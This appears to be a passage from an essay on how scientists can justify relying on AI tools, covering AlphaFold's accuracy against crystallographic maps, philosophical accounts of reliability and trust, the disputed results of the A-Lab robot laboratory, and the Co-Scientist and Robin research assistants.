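Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal, compute a map of where its electrons are, and then build a model of the protein to fit the map. Because the builder can make mistakes, some researchers had suggested that when AlphaFold disagreed with a published model, AlphaFold might be right. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. They compared both the predictions and the published models with 102 maps that they had computed from X-ray data without using the published models. They had used AlphaFold's predictions in computing the maps, which if anything should have favoured AlphaFold.

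The published models matched the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Some predictions were right in each small region but slightly bent or stretched overall. When the team warped each prediction to remove such distortions, the average correlation rose to 0.67, so distortion explained a little over a third of the gap.

A protein's shape also varies from one crystal to another, so some disagreement is normal. To measure this variation, the team compared pairs of published structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. These typically differed by 0.6 angstroms, while predictions differed from published models by 1.0. Among amino acids that AlphaFold had predicted with moderate or high confidence, 20 per cent of side chains pointed a different way from those in the published model, and 7 per cent of all these side chains were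 clearly incompatible with the map. For the paired crystals, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. The predictions were no better for the 733 amino acids that the original experimenters had singled out in their papers, of which 53, again 7 per cent, were incompatible with the data.

### What the confidence score tells a biologist

AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to every amino acid, which biologists call pLDDT. It runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how accurately AlphaFold has placed that amino acid relative to its neighbours. Biologists treat anything above 90 as very high confidence. Terwilliger and colleagues checked the score by measuring how far predicted positions lay from those in the published models:

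| Confidence score | Median error (angstroms) | Share with an error over 2 angstroms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Errors grow steadily as the score falls, so a biologist can use it to decide which parts of a prediction to ignore. But if a protein has 300 amino acids and all of them score above 90, she should expect about 30 to be more than 2 angstroms out of place, and she can't tell from the score which ones. In one of the 102 proteins, AlphaFold placed a stretch of six amino acids with scores above 90 in the wrong part of the map, while the published model fitted the map closely there.

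The score is also local. If a protein consists of two compact lobes joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold may get each lobe right but the angle between them wrong. The error in the distance between two atoms was typically about 0.1 angstroms for close neighbours and 0.7 for atoms about 50 angstroms apart. The score of a protein on its own also doesn't indicate how its shape changes when a drug or another molecule binds to it. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, does predict structures that include such molecules.

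Low scores are ambiguous as well. Only 36 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins score above 90. AlphaFold has failed on some of the rest, but many probably belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape for an experiment to find.

### Hypotheses for some users, data for others

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses", and crystallographers use them in a way that fits this advice. An X-ray detector records the brightness of each scattered beam but not its phase, the relative timing of the waves, which crystallographers need to compute a map of the protein's electron density. In molecular replacement, they borrow approximate phases from a similar, already solved structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes proteins for which every starting structure from the Protein Data Bank had failed but an AlphaFold prediction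 worked. According to *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, AlphaFold's predictions have opened the technique to proteins with no known relatives in the archive.

*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* presents a tool that automates much of this work by alternating between predicting a structure and rebuilding it against the X-ray data. Phases taken from a predicted structure can bias the electron density map towards that structure, so crystallographers hold back a small share of the X-ray data and check whether the finished model predicts it. This check lets a crystallographer keep full authority over the result, because she can use it to detect a wrong model without having to assess AlphaFold's weights.

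Other users skip the experiment. Zakharova reports that most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value. A drug developer, for example, may have a program generate molecules to fit a predicted structure, then test the most promising ones in the laboratory. The developer does not test the structure itself, since the point of using AlphaFold was to avoid that work. If every molecule fails, the developer does not know whether the structure was wrong or the molecules were badly designed. Frigg and Reiss described the same difficulty with failed simulations.

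Structural biologists are more cautious. In a survey by Hill and Stein, which the Genuine Intelligence Project cites, only 6 per cent said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results. The project also reports that researchers have been publishing more experimental structures than before. Structural biologists' caution is compatible with others' greater trust, because how much an error matters depends on the use. An error of 1 angstrom can ruin the design of a drug, but it hardly matters to a biologist who wants to know whether two proteins are distantly related, since such proteins may differ by 2 or 3 angstroms anyway.

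### Computational reliabilism

The developer who takes a structure at face value still needs a reason to believe it. The best-known account of what justifies believing the results of opaque computations is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) set out in *Grounds for Trust*. They take Humphreys's notion of opacity to mean that a person cannot survey all the steps that justify a result. If believing a result required such a survey, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most simulations.

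Durán and Formanek drop the requirement. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable coffee machine made today's good espresso, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas one good cup from an unreliable machine is no reason to expect another. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine heats the water.

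Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, so the believer need not be able to show that it is. Durán and Formanek hold that a scientist who uses a test to show that a simulation is reliable must also have reasons to think the test is reliable. This could lead to a regress, and they admit they cannot tell where the chain of reasons ends. In AlphaFold's case the chain is fairly short. It runs from the system to the CASP comparison, then to crystallography, then to the physics of X-rays, and people can follow every link after the first.

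Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, all of them outside the computation. The first is verification and validation. Verification, which checks the calculation, is of little use for AlphaFold because the network has no equations of folding to solve. Validation compares results with measurements, as the CASP contest and the comparison with 102 maps both do. Durán and Formanek consider this stronger evidence than expert opinion, and it is by far the strongest evidence AlphaFold has.

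Robustness, their second source, is agreement between models that differ in important ways. They cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though one predicted a peak 5 to 10 per cent larger. A biologist can likewise compare AlphaFold with RoseTTAFold, a system from a university laboratory. But both learned from the Protein Data Bank, so they may share its gaps and make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

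The remaining sources are a history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. AlphaFold's history includes the crystal structures that its predictions helped to solve, each of which also tested a prediction. Biologists helped to design the system, and experts can also check its predictions. A biochemist may notice, for example, that a predicted structure puts together two parts of a protein that she knows from other experiments are far apart.

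In *Beyond transparency*, Durán later extends the account to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, integration with established science, and scrutiny by the scientific community. Durán's main example shows why accuracy, a technical indicator, is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to chance, as it should if the original result did not come merely from overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because the network had no connection to what is known about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions.

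AlphaFold does well on this point. Its output is a claim about where atoms are, which chemists can compare with known bond lengths and with the effects of mutations. The community has also scrutinized it, for example in the study of the 102 maps. However, computational reliabilism does not include a rule for weighing the indicators against each other or for deciding how much reliability is enough. Durán accepts this, and adds that the weight of an indicator depends on context. The account explains why a biologist may believe an untraceable prediction, but she must still judge whether to believe a particular one.

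### Proteins unlike those already tested

A good record on past proteins may not carry over to new kinds. Zakharova raises this objection to computational reliabilism. Nobody can validate a prediction for a protein whose structure is unknown, and experts cannot vouch for claims that go beyond what they know. Yet those predictions make AlphaFold valuable. Durán concedes something similar when he writes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, Watson for Oncology, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors.

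One reply is that every CASP target was an unknown structure when the teams submitted their predictions. AlphaFold has also supplied working starting models for proteins with a fold that nobody had seen before. Biologists can test its predictions for a new kind of protein by sampling. Suppose AlphaFold has predicted structures for 10,000 members of a newly discovered family. If a laboratory measures 20 of them, chosen at random, and 19 agree with the predictions, it has good evidence about the other 9,980 without knowing anything about the model's weights.

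The reply works only where someone can measure the structures. If eight of the 20 proteins will not form crystals and no other method works either, the remaining twelve are no longer a random sample, and the missing eight may be the ones AlphaFold gets wrong. The objection therefore still holds for proteins like these. Proteins that are hard to measure are underrepresented in both the archive AlphaFold learned from and the contests that tested it, and they are also the ones for which biologists most need predictions.

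Zakharova also doubts that a record of success can turn a single prediction into scientific knowledge. Someone who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins does not know from that alone that her own ticket will lose. On this view, a prediction counts as scientific knowledge only if it follows from a principle that is itself scientific knowledge, as the return of Halley's comet follows from the laws of motion. Zakharova still wants to count AlphaFold's predictions as knowledge, and so concludes that the network has learned a principle of folding that science knows although no human being does. The argument draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social institution and that no individual needs to have it.

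The premise gives this strong conclusion little support. Zakharova leaves open whether the network has learned how proteins fold or found shortcuts that happen to give the right shape. The lottery comparison also matters less for practice than for the definition of knowledge, since the ticket holder is right to plan on losing. Bird's account requires mechanisms that filter out false claims, and the ones Zakharova lists include peer-reviewed studies of AlphaFold's accuracy, which people carry out. Even if science could know a principle that no person knows, it would still depend on people to find out when the predictions were wrong.

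### Who can vouch for an opaque system

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that evidence of reliability leaves out something that science needs. Modern research is collective, and nobody can check everything. A biologist who cannot follow her colleague's statistics has to depend on him. She does more than predict that his results will be right, because she also trusts him not to invent data or cut corners, and can hold him to account if he does. Koskinen follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. Someone crossing a bridge, for example, can trust its engineers but can only rely on the bridge itself.

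On this view, which Koskinen says most social epistemologists accept, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand because someone else understands it and answers for it. This justification fails for a neural network that is opaque even to its developers, because no one can take full responsibility for it. The network can't take responsibility either, because it cannot be blamed. Scientists then depend on it much as they would on a colleague, except that nobody answers for its work.

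Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her AI system might together count as one responsible agent, as some philosophers say of a person and a notebook. For that, the scientist would have to be able to notice when the system goes wrong. Researchers designed a small printed patch of colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. A scientist would notice if her classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might well miss an equally serious error that looked less absurd. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes what scientists do, but objects that it does not address who is responsible.

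In a footnote, she agrees with Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science, that opacity does no harm when scientists use a system only to come up with hypotheses and justify them by other means. Her argument therefore applies to the drug developer, for whom the AlphaFold prediction is the only evidence about the structure, but not to crystallographers who use a prediction as a starting model.

Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen, arguing that depending on an opaque system requires reliability, which researchers can establish by experiment for a given context. Researchers still need to trust the people who evaluated the system. A drug developer, for example, needs to trust that CASP's assessors compared predicted structures with experimental ones honestly and competently, and the assessors can take full responsibility for that comparison. Peters (2024),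 in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers can also be responsible for an AI system's processing even when that processing is opaque, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable in any empirical science, with or without AI.

The history of aspirin supports Ortmann's side. Doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and the people who vouched for it were those who had tested it on patients. Koskinen's standard, that someone must fully grasp how an instrument works, would have ruled this out. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, holds that the principles which entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new, so the disagreement about novelty continues. But for well-tested kinds of protein, some people can take responsibility for the claim that matters, which is about how often and how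 badly the predictions fail.

Koskinen's worry still applies where nobody has done the testing, because Ortmann's reply depends on an evaluator. It also applies to users who never look at the evaluations. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, observes that scientists who use learned instruments often did not build them, and that their trust frequently rests on an institution's reputation or on reported performance figures. A developer who relies on AlphaFold because its creators won a Nobel Prize is not relying on any evaluation of how it performs on the kind of protein she is working on.

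### Whether AlphaFold is an authority

If biologists may rely on AlphaFold, perhaps they should also defer to it in Zagzebski's sense, letting its prediction replace their own reasons. The usual objection is that an authority must know or understand its subject much better than the people who defer to it, and that AI systems do not know or understand anything. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that large language models give us reason to revise the standard view of authority so that such systems can qualify.

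Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue against the idea that an AI system's high accuracy obliges people to follow it. Drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities of the knower, they argue that an AI system lacks the understanding that expertise requires, though a person and an AI system working together can be both an expert and an authority. A summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich adds that AI on its own can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, is more open to comparing AI systems with experts, and suggests that our relation to some opaque systems may be similar enough to a layperson's relation to an expert to guide the ethical use of those systems.

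Whether it makes sense to defer to AlphaFold depends on what other evidence the biologist has. A crystallographer with a map should treat the prediction as one piece of evidence, weighed by its confidence score, and not let it replace her own reasons. If she had let it replace them for the stretch of six amino acids that ran through the wrong part of the map, she would have thrown away the evidence that exposed the error. A chemist with only a sequence has almost no reasons of her own to replace, so she will believe whatever shape the system gives her, which is Zagzebski's content-independence. That is sensible if the protein is of a well-tested kind and the score is high.

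AlphaFold can serve as an authority for a chemist whether or not it understands anything, but it cannot certify its own predictions. Its confidence score comes from the same network as the predicted structure, and biologists know how reliable a score of 90 is only because people compared thousands of scored positions with experimental measurements.

A biologist with experimental data on a protein could still overturn AlphaFold's prediction for it. Without such data, she can judge only the system's record on similar proteins. Her authority then lies in deciding what to infer from the prediction, and she can refuse to rely on it for a kind of protein or a level of detail that nobody has tested.

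## The A-Lab: a dispute over what a robot laboratory had made

Biologists check AlphaFold's predictions by measuring proteins themselves, and AI assistants that only propose hypotheses in biology leave people to run the experiments and interpret the measurements. At the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, machines do both jobs. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon concluded that it had discovered nothing new.

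### Seventeen days of experiments

People set the rules for choosing targets. Szymanski and colleagues searched the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds that were predicted to be stable or very nearly stable but were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard collection of experimentally reported structures. They excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, along with any composition that appeared in a handbook or in data extracted from some 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were expected to survive in air, and from these the team picked the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

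For each target, a machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes based on published recipes for similar compounds, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program planned new recipes using its records of the failures. The first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, produced two simpler phosphates that would release almost no energy by reacting further. The program then tried ingredients that might avoid this pair and found a route through a different intermediate compound, which gave a product that was 75 per cent target.

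People refilled the powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with jammed robots. The A-Lab's software analysed the X-ray patterns to judge whether each of the 353 recipes had worked, but the team analysed a pattern by hand when the software's fit was poor.

### What an X-ray pattern can and cannot show

The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. When X-rays hit the crystal, the reflections from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which depend on the distance d between the layers and the wavelength λ of the X-rays:

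λ = 2d sin θ

The detector records a peak at twice the angle θ. At a common laboratory X-ray wavelength of 1.54 angstroms, layers that repeat every 4.2 angstroms give a peak at about 21 degrees, and those that repeat every 2.1 angstroms give one at about 43 degrees. The height of a peak depends on how many electrons the atoms in the layers have. In a powder, the tiny crystals face in all directions, so one scan picks up every set of layers, and the series of peaks works rather like a fingerprint.

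Different arrangements of atoms can produce nearly the same X-ray diffraction pattern. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. In a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random. If the two elements have very different numbers of electrons, ordering them can add peaks to the pattern or noticeably change the heights of existing ones. If they have similar numbers, they scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered patterns look almost identical.

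The A-Lab identified its products in two steps. First, a neural network compared the measured pattern with simulated patterns of known compounds and the target, and one hundred randomly thinned versions of the network voted on which compounds were present. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, a standard technique in which software calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated curve fits the measured one as closely as possible. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained this program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and rewarded it for reducing the mismatch between the curves.

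A small mismatch shows that the proposed structure fits, but another structure might fit just as well. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because its calculation method cannot represent a position that is half one element and half another. The team had also given the system no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so it apparently could not compare a target with a known disordered version.

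### Two disputed compounds

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised doubts on social media soon after the paper appeared, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to help with a fuller analysis. They and five colleagues published it as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024).

One of the disputed compounds was Mg₃NiO₄. The robots had failed to make it, but the team reported success after regrinding the powder by hand and heating it again. In the predicted structure, nickel sits at the corners of a cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces, so layers of only magnesium alternate with layers that are half nickel. This pattern repeats about every 4.2 angstroms and should give a peak at 21 degrees. If the two metals are instead mixed at random across these positions, every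 layer is the same on average, the pattern repeats every 2.1 angstroms, and the peak disappears.

Leeman and colleagues found no peak at 21 degrees. They also checked the width of the cube, which is 4.214 angstroms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. The sample's width is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected if nickel has randomly replaced a quarter of the magnesium. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades. The A-Lab team's structure file had the metals mixed at random, so the team had fitted a structure other than the predicted one.

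Unlike in that case, the X-ray pattern could not settle the question for Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃. The A-Lab reported that it had made this compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen in its predicted form, with tin and antimony in separate positions. Because tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, this ordered version has almost the same pattern as a disordered one, in which the two elements share positions. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's pattern with the disordered version, which chemists had reported in 1986, plus some tin oxide.

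The fit does not prove that the sample was disordered. But Leeman and colleagues argue that chemists should not infer a new substance when known ones explain the evidence, so the A-Lab team had to show that the atoms were ordered. That standard seems right for a claim of discovery, but the A-Lab's software had shown only that the data were compatible with what its makers hoped to find.

### The critics' count

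Leeman and colleagues didn't have the original data files, so they traced the plots in the paper's supplement with digitising software. Because the software had trouble reading the dots that marked the measurements, they reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference. They then ran their own refinements with the same software package as the A-Lab. They acknowledged that working from plots gave them poorer data and that others might improve on their fits.

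They examined 43 compounds, comprising 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as successes and seven that had formed only in smaller amounts. They found four kinds of problem among the 36:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
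| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Only one of the 36 compounds, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had no problems, and some had several. The A-Lab had found a better route to this phosphate after its first recipes failed. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the laboratory had made it and two other compounds, a success rate of 3 out of 58, or 5 per cent. Other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so by the usual standard none was a discovery.

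Half of the 36 fits were so poor that a trained chemist could see the problem from the plot. Leeman and colleagues explain why a program that minimises mismatch could still go wrong. A small missing peak barely changes the overall mismatch, but its absence can refute the claim that the atoms are ordered, while a peak of the same size from a minor impurity may not matter. To judge which peaks matter, a chemist has to know what question the experiment is meant to answer.

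### The reply and the correction

Chemistry World (2024) reports that Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded to Palgrave in December 2023. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also posted additional data, which, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. Such data help answer the critics' doubts about whether an element had entered the crystal at all, but they cannot show whether the atoms are ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements in the same proportions.

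Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues formally corrected the paper in January 2026, more than two years after publication. In *Author Correction*, they stated that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They had refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive from X-rays alone. The success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63 per cent, and the title ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

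The gap between 63 and 5 per cent comes partly from a disagreement about what counts as making a compound. The corrected paper counts a disordered version as a success if it keeps the target's overall composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The team's rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can turn a given set of ingredients into a compound of the right composition, but a disordered product doesn't settle whether the predicted structure exists. The two sides also disagree about whether some of the patterns show the target at all, and here the team's manual refits are better evidence than its automated ones, though the same team made both.

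The revised supplement gives another reason for caution. Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 44 of the 57 targets. Such reports exist for 38 of the 42 targets that the team confirmed, made by hand or judged inconclusive, but for only six of the 15 that it failed to make. This pattern suggests that the A-Lab did best with compounds that chemists had already made or that were closely related to those, though such compounds may simply be easier to make.

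### Why outsiders could overturn the result

The A-Lab team had published a plot of the diffraction pattern and a structure file for each claimed success. Leeman and colleagues could check these against the physics of diffraction and a database of structures that other people had measured, neither of which depended on the A-Lab's software. They could therefore reject an identification without knowing why the neural network had made it.

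Without the plots, Leeman and colleagues could still have searched the literature for the 41 formulas and challenged the word "novel". But they could not have seen that the peak at 21 degrees was missing or that half of the fits were poor. They would have had to make the compounds again, which is possible for a few but slow for dozens. The plots would have been much less useful without an independent standard. Leeman and colleagues nearly lacked one for the most complex phosphates, whose structures have so many adjustable details that a wrong model can fit well. For four of these, they concluded only that the poor fits were no evidence of a new material.

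An uncorrected mistake could also have spread. The A-Lab used its own identifications to choose the next recipe and to build a list of 88 reactions for later experiments. Other researchers might have trained their models on the reported successes.

However, the A-Lab team and *Nature*'s reviewers had the evidence before publication and did not stop the claim. Challenging it took specialists willing to spend weeks on someone else's data, and even they declined to refit all 43 patterns because they considered it the A-Lab team's job to prove its claims. This kind of checking gets harder as laboratories speed up. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported in July 2026 that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher.

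### Whether better software changes the lesson

Some of the A-Lab's mistakes have a technical remedy. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), from Ceder's own group, describes a program that searches through plausible combinations of known compounds and refines the promising ones. If several combinations fit, it lists them all and leaves the choice to experts or further measurements. It can also test whether a supposed new mixture of two compounds is just the two lying side by side in the powder. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reviews machine-learning models that can catch the problem earlier by flagging predicted ordered structures that are likely to be disordered in practice.

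Language models do not yet remove the need for such checks. *AutoXRD* (2026) tested ten recent models in 1,340 runs and found them best at judging whether to accept a refinement, but substantially weaker at carrying one out. It used fixed numerical checks, rather than the language model, to decide whether to accept each step.

Some predictions of ordered structures are correct. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 attempted compounds formed in the predicted ordered structure, at compositions that nobody had reported. In another study, chemists found new compounds in only one of six predicted systems, and these were not the predicted ones. Chemists can only tell whether a prediction is correct by measuring the compound with a method that can distinguish ordered from disordered structures.

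For the tin and antimony compound, better software could at most report that the X-ray pattern is inconclusive. Chemists would need other evidence, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that X-rays cannot. If software did become reliable enough to handle routine patterns alone, chemists would have to judge it by its record, as biologists judge AlphaFold, and that record must include hard cases. Szymanski and colleagues had tested their refinement program on three mixtures of two known compounds, and it recovered roughly the right proportions. This was a fair test of whether the program could measure how much of each compound was present, but not of whether it could tell a new compound from a known one.

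Chemists could overturn the A-Lab's results at the evaluation stage, by refitting the published diffraction patterns against known structures, and at the inference stage, by refusing to call a known compound new. The team's choices during development shaped the results but did not by themselves reveal the mistakes.

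## AI research assistants and AI-written papers: what experts and reviewers catch

Unlike the A-Lab, many newer AI research assistants leave the laboratory work to people. They read the literature and suggest a hypothesis and an experiment, which a scientist then carries out. Scientists can therefore check a suggestion without following the system's reasoning. If a suggested drug does nothing to cells in a dish, that result refutes the suggestion however the system arrived at it. Reviewers lose this check when an AI system both runs its own experiments on a computer and writes the paper, because they usually see only the finished text.

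In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. Both AI assistants depend on human experimenters. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's press release, reports that both teams expect a scientist always to be in the loop. As Ratti pointed out, being in the loop is not the same as having control, so it matters what the scientists in the loop did.

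### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. The system runs several copies of Google's Gemini language model, which its makers call agents, each with different instructions. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature and another criticises them. A third compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates, in what Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) calls a "tournament of ideas". Other agents combine and refine the winners, which then re-enter the tournament.

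The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent has a 76 per cent chance of winning. A win raises a hypothesis's rating, and an unexpected win raises it more. But the judge is also a language model, so if it has learned something false about a protein, hypotheses that contain the same error will tend to win.

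Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, acknowledge that the rating is "not based on an independent ground truth", and describe two checks on it. On a set of difficult science questions with known answers, answers with higher ratings were more often correct. On 11 open research goals, experts tended to prefer the outputs with higher ratings, though the sample was small. The science questions already had answers and the experts were judging novelty and likely impact, so an experiment is still needed to show that a highly rated new hypothesis is true.

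### Three laboratory tests

The Google team tested Co-Scientist on three biomedical problems, with experts guiding it. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it suggested drugs researchers had developed for other purposes. Some of them slowed leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes at doses a patient could plausibly receive. Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

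The second problem was liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how a cell uses its genes without altering the DNA sequence. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in such changes. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a Stanford professor and co-author, chose two other targets from the literature. The team gave drugs against all five targets, together with a protein that causes scarring, to organoids, which are tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

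Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. The drug against the third did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's two targets worked. The comparison favours Co-Scientist, but five targets are very few. Someone picking three of the five at random would include both of the successful ones 30 per cent of the time.

The experiment also corrected the impression left by Gottweis and Natarajan, who had announced about seven months before the paper appeared that all the treatments Co-Scientist suggested for fibrosis showed promising activity. One target in three failed, which is normal in drug research, but readers of the announcement would not have known about it.

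Peltz said in PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the team had used a single prompt, which he had prepared carefully to name both the area of biology and the experimental method. He added that in most cases a scientist needs to go back and forth with the system to define the question better.

The third test resembled a held-out test because the answer was unpublished. Biologists at Imperial College London had discovered how certain mobile pieces of DNA end up in many species of bacteria. They found that these pieces, which travel in virus-like shells, can use the tails of different viruses to enter different hosts. Given the question, Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation. Dnews, a Greek news site, reports that the system reached the hypothesis in a few days, while the scientists took nearly ten years.

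This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can find a correct explanation by combining published work. The comparison of days with years is less informative, because the biologists spent part of those years working out which question to ask and doing the experiments that showed the answer was right. Without those experiments, they could not have known whether Co-Scientist's plausible hypothesis was correct.

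### Robin and two analyses of one drug

Robin goes further than Co-Scientist because it also analyses experimental results. In *Robin*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe giving the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease and a way of testing drugs against each, and a language model ranked these proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that clears away worn-out fragments of the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more debris, and ranked 30 candidates.

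The researchers tested the top five. Robin had recommended feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads that glow once swallowed, because they were easier to get. One compound, Y-27632, increased uptake. Robin proposed an experiment to see which genes the compound affected, and then a second round of drugs. The researchers tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

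Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found that the drug helped, but Robin's estimate was more than four times as large.

Flow cytometry leaves plenty of room for such differences. A machine passes cells one at a time through a laser beam and records how brightly each glows. The analyst then draws boundaries, called gates, to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells, and may draw another to decide which cells count as having swallowed beads. Suppose 2 per cent of untreated cells and 15 per cent of treated cells exceed a strict brightness threshold, a 7.5-fold increase. For the same cells, a looser threshold might admit 40 per cent of the untreated and 70 per cent of the treated, a 1.75-fold increase.

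Ghareeb and colleagues recognise that gating varies between human scientists, and that Robin's analyses vary between runs on the same data. Robin can therefore analyse the data ten times and look for a consensus. This averages out random variation but cannot remove an error that most runs share. A biologist with the raw data can look at where each analysis drew its gates and decide which make sense.

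In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) wrote that people carried out the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". "Entirely" is too strong, because people chose the disease, changed the test material and decided when a candidate was good enough to stop. They also report that the data-analysis agent relies heavily on prompts written by experts in the field.

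The idea was a modest step from the literature. Other researchers had already suggested drugs of this type for wet macular degeneration, and Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells take up more debris. Robin connected these findings to the dry form of the disease, apparently for the first time. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse's team accepted that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 move that astonished human experts.

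The *Nature* version added tests in primary human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and had never been proposed for dry macular degeneration. Neither drug has been shown to help patients with the disease. Bead uptake in a dish is a stand-in for the disease, and only a clinical trial can show whether people who take either drug keep more of their sight.

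### An hour spent correcting the question

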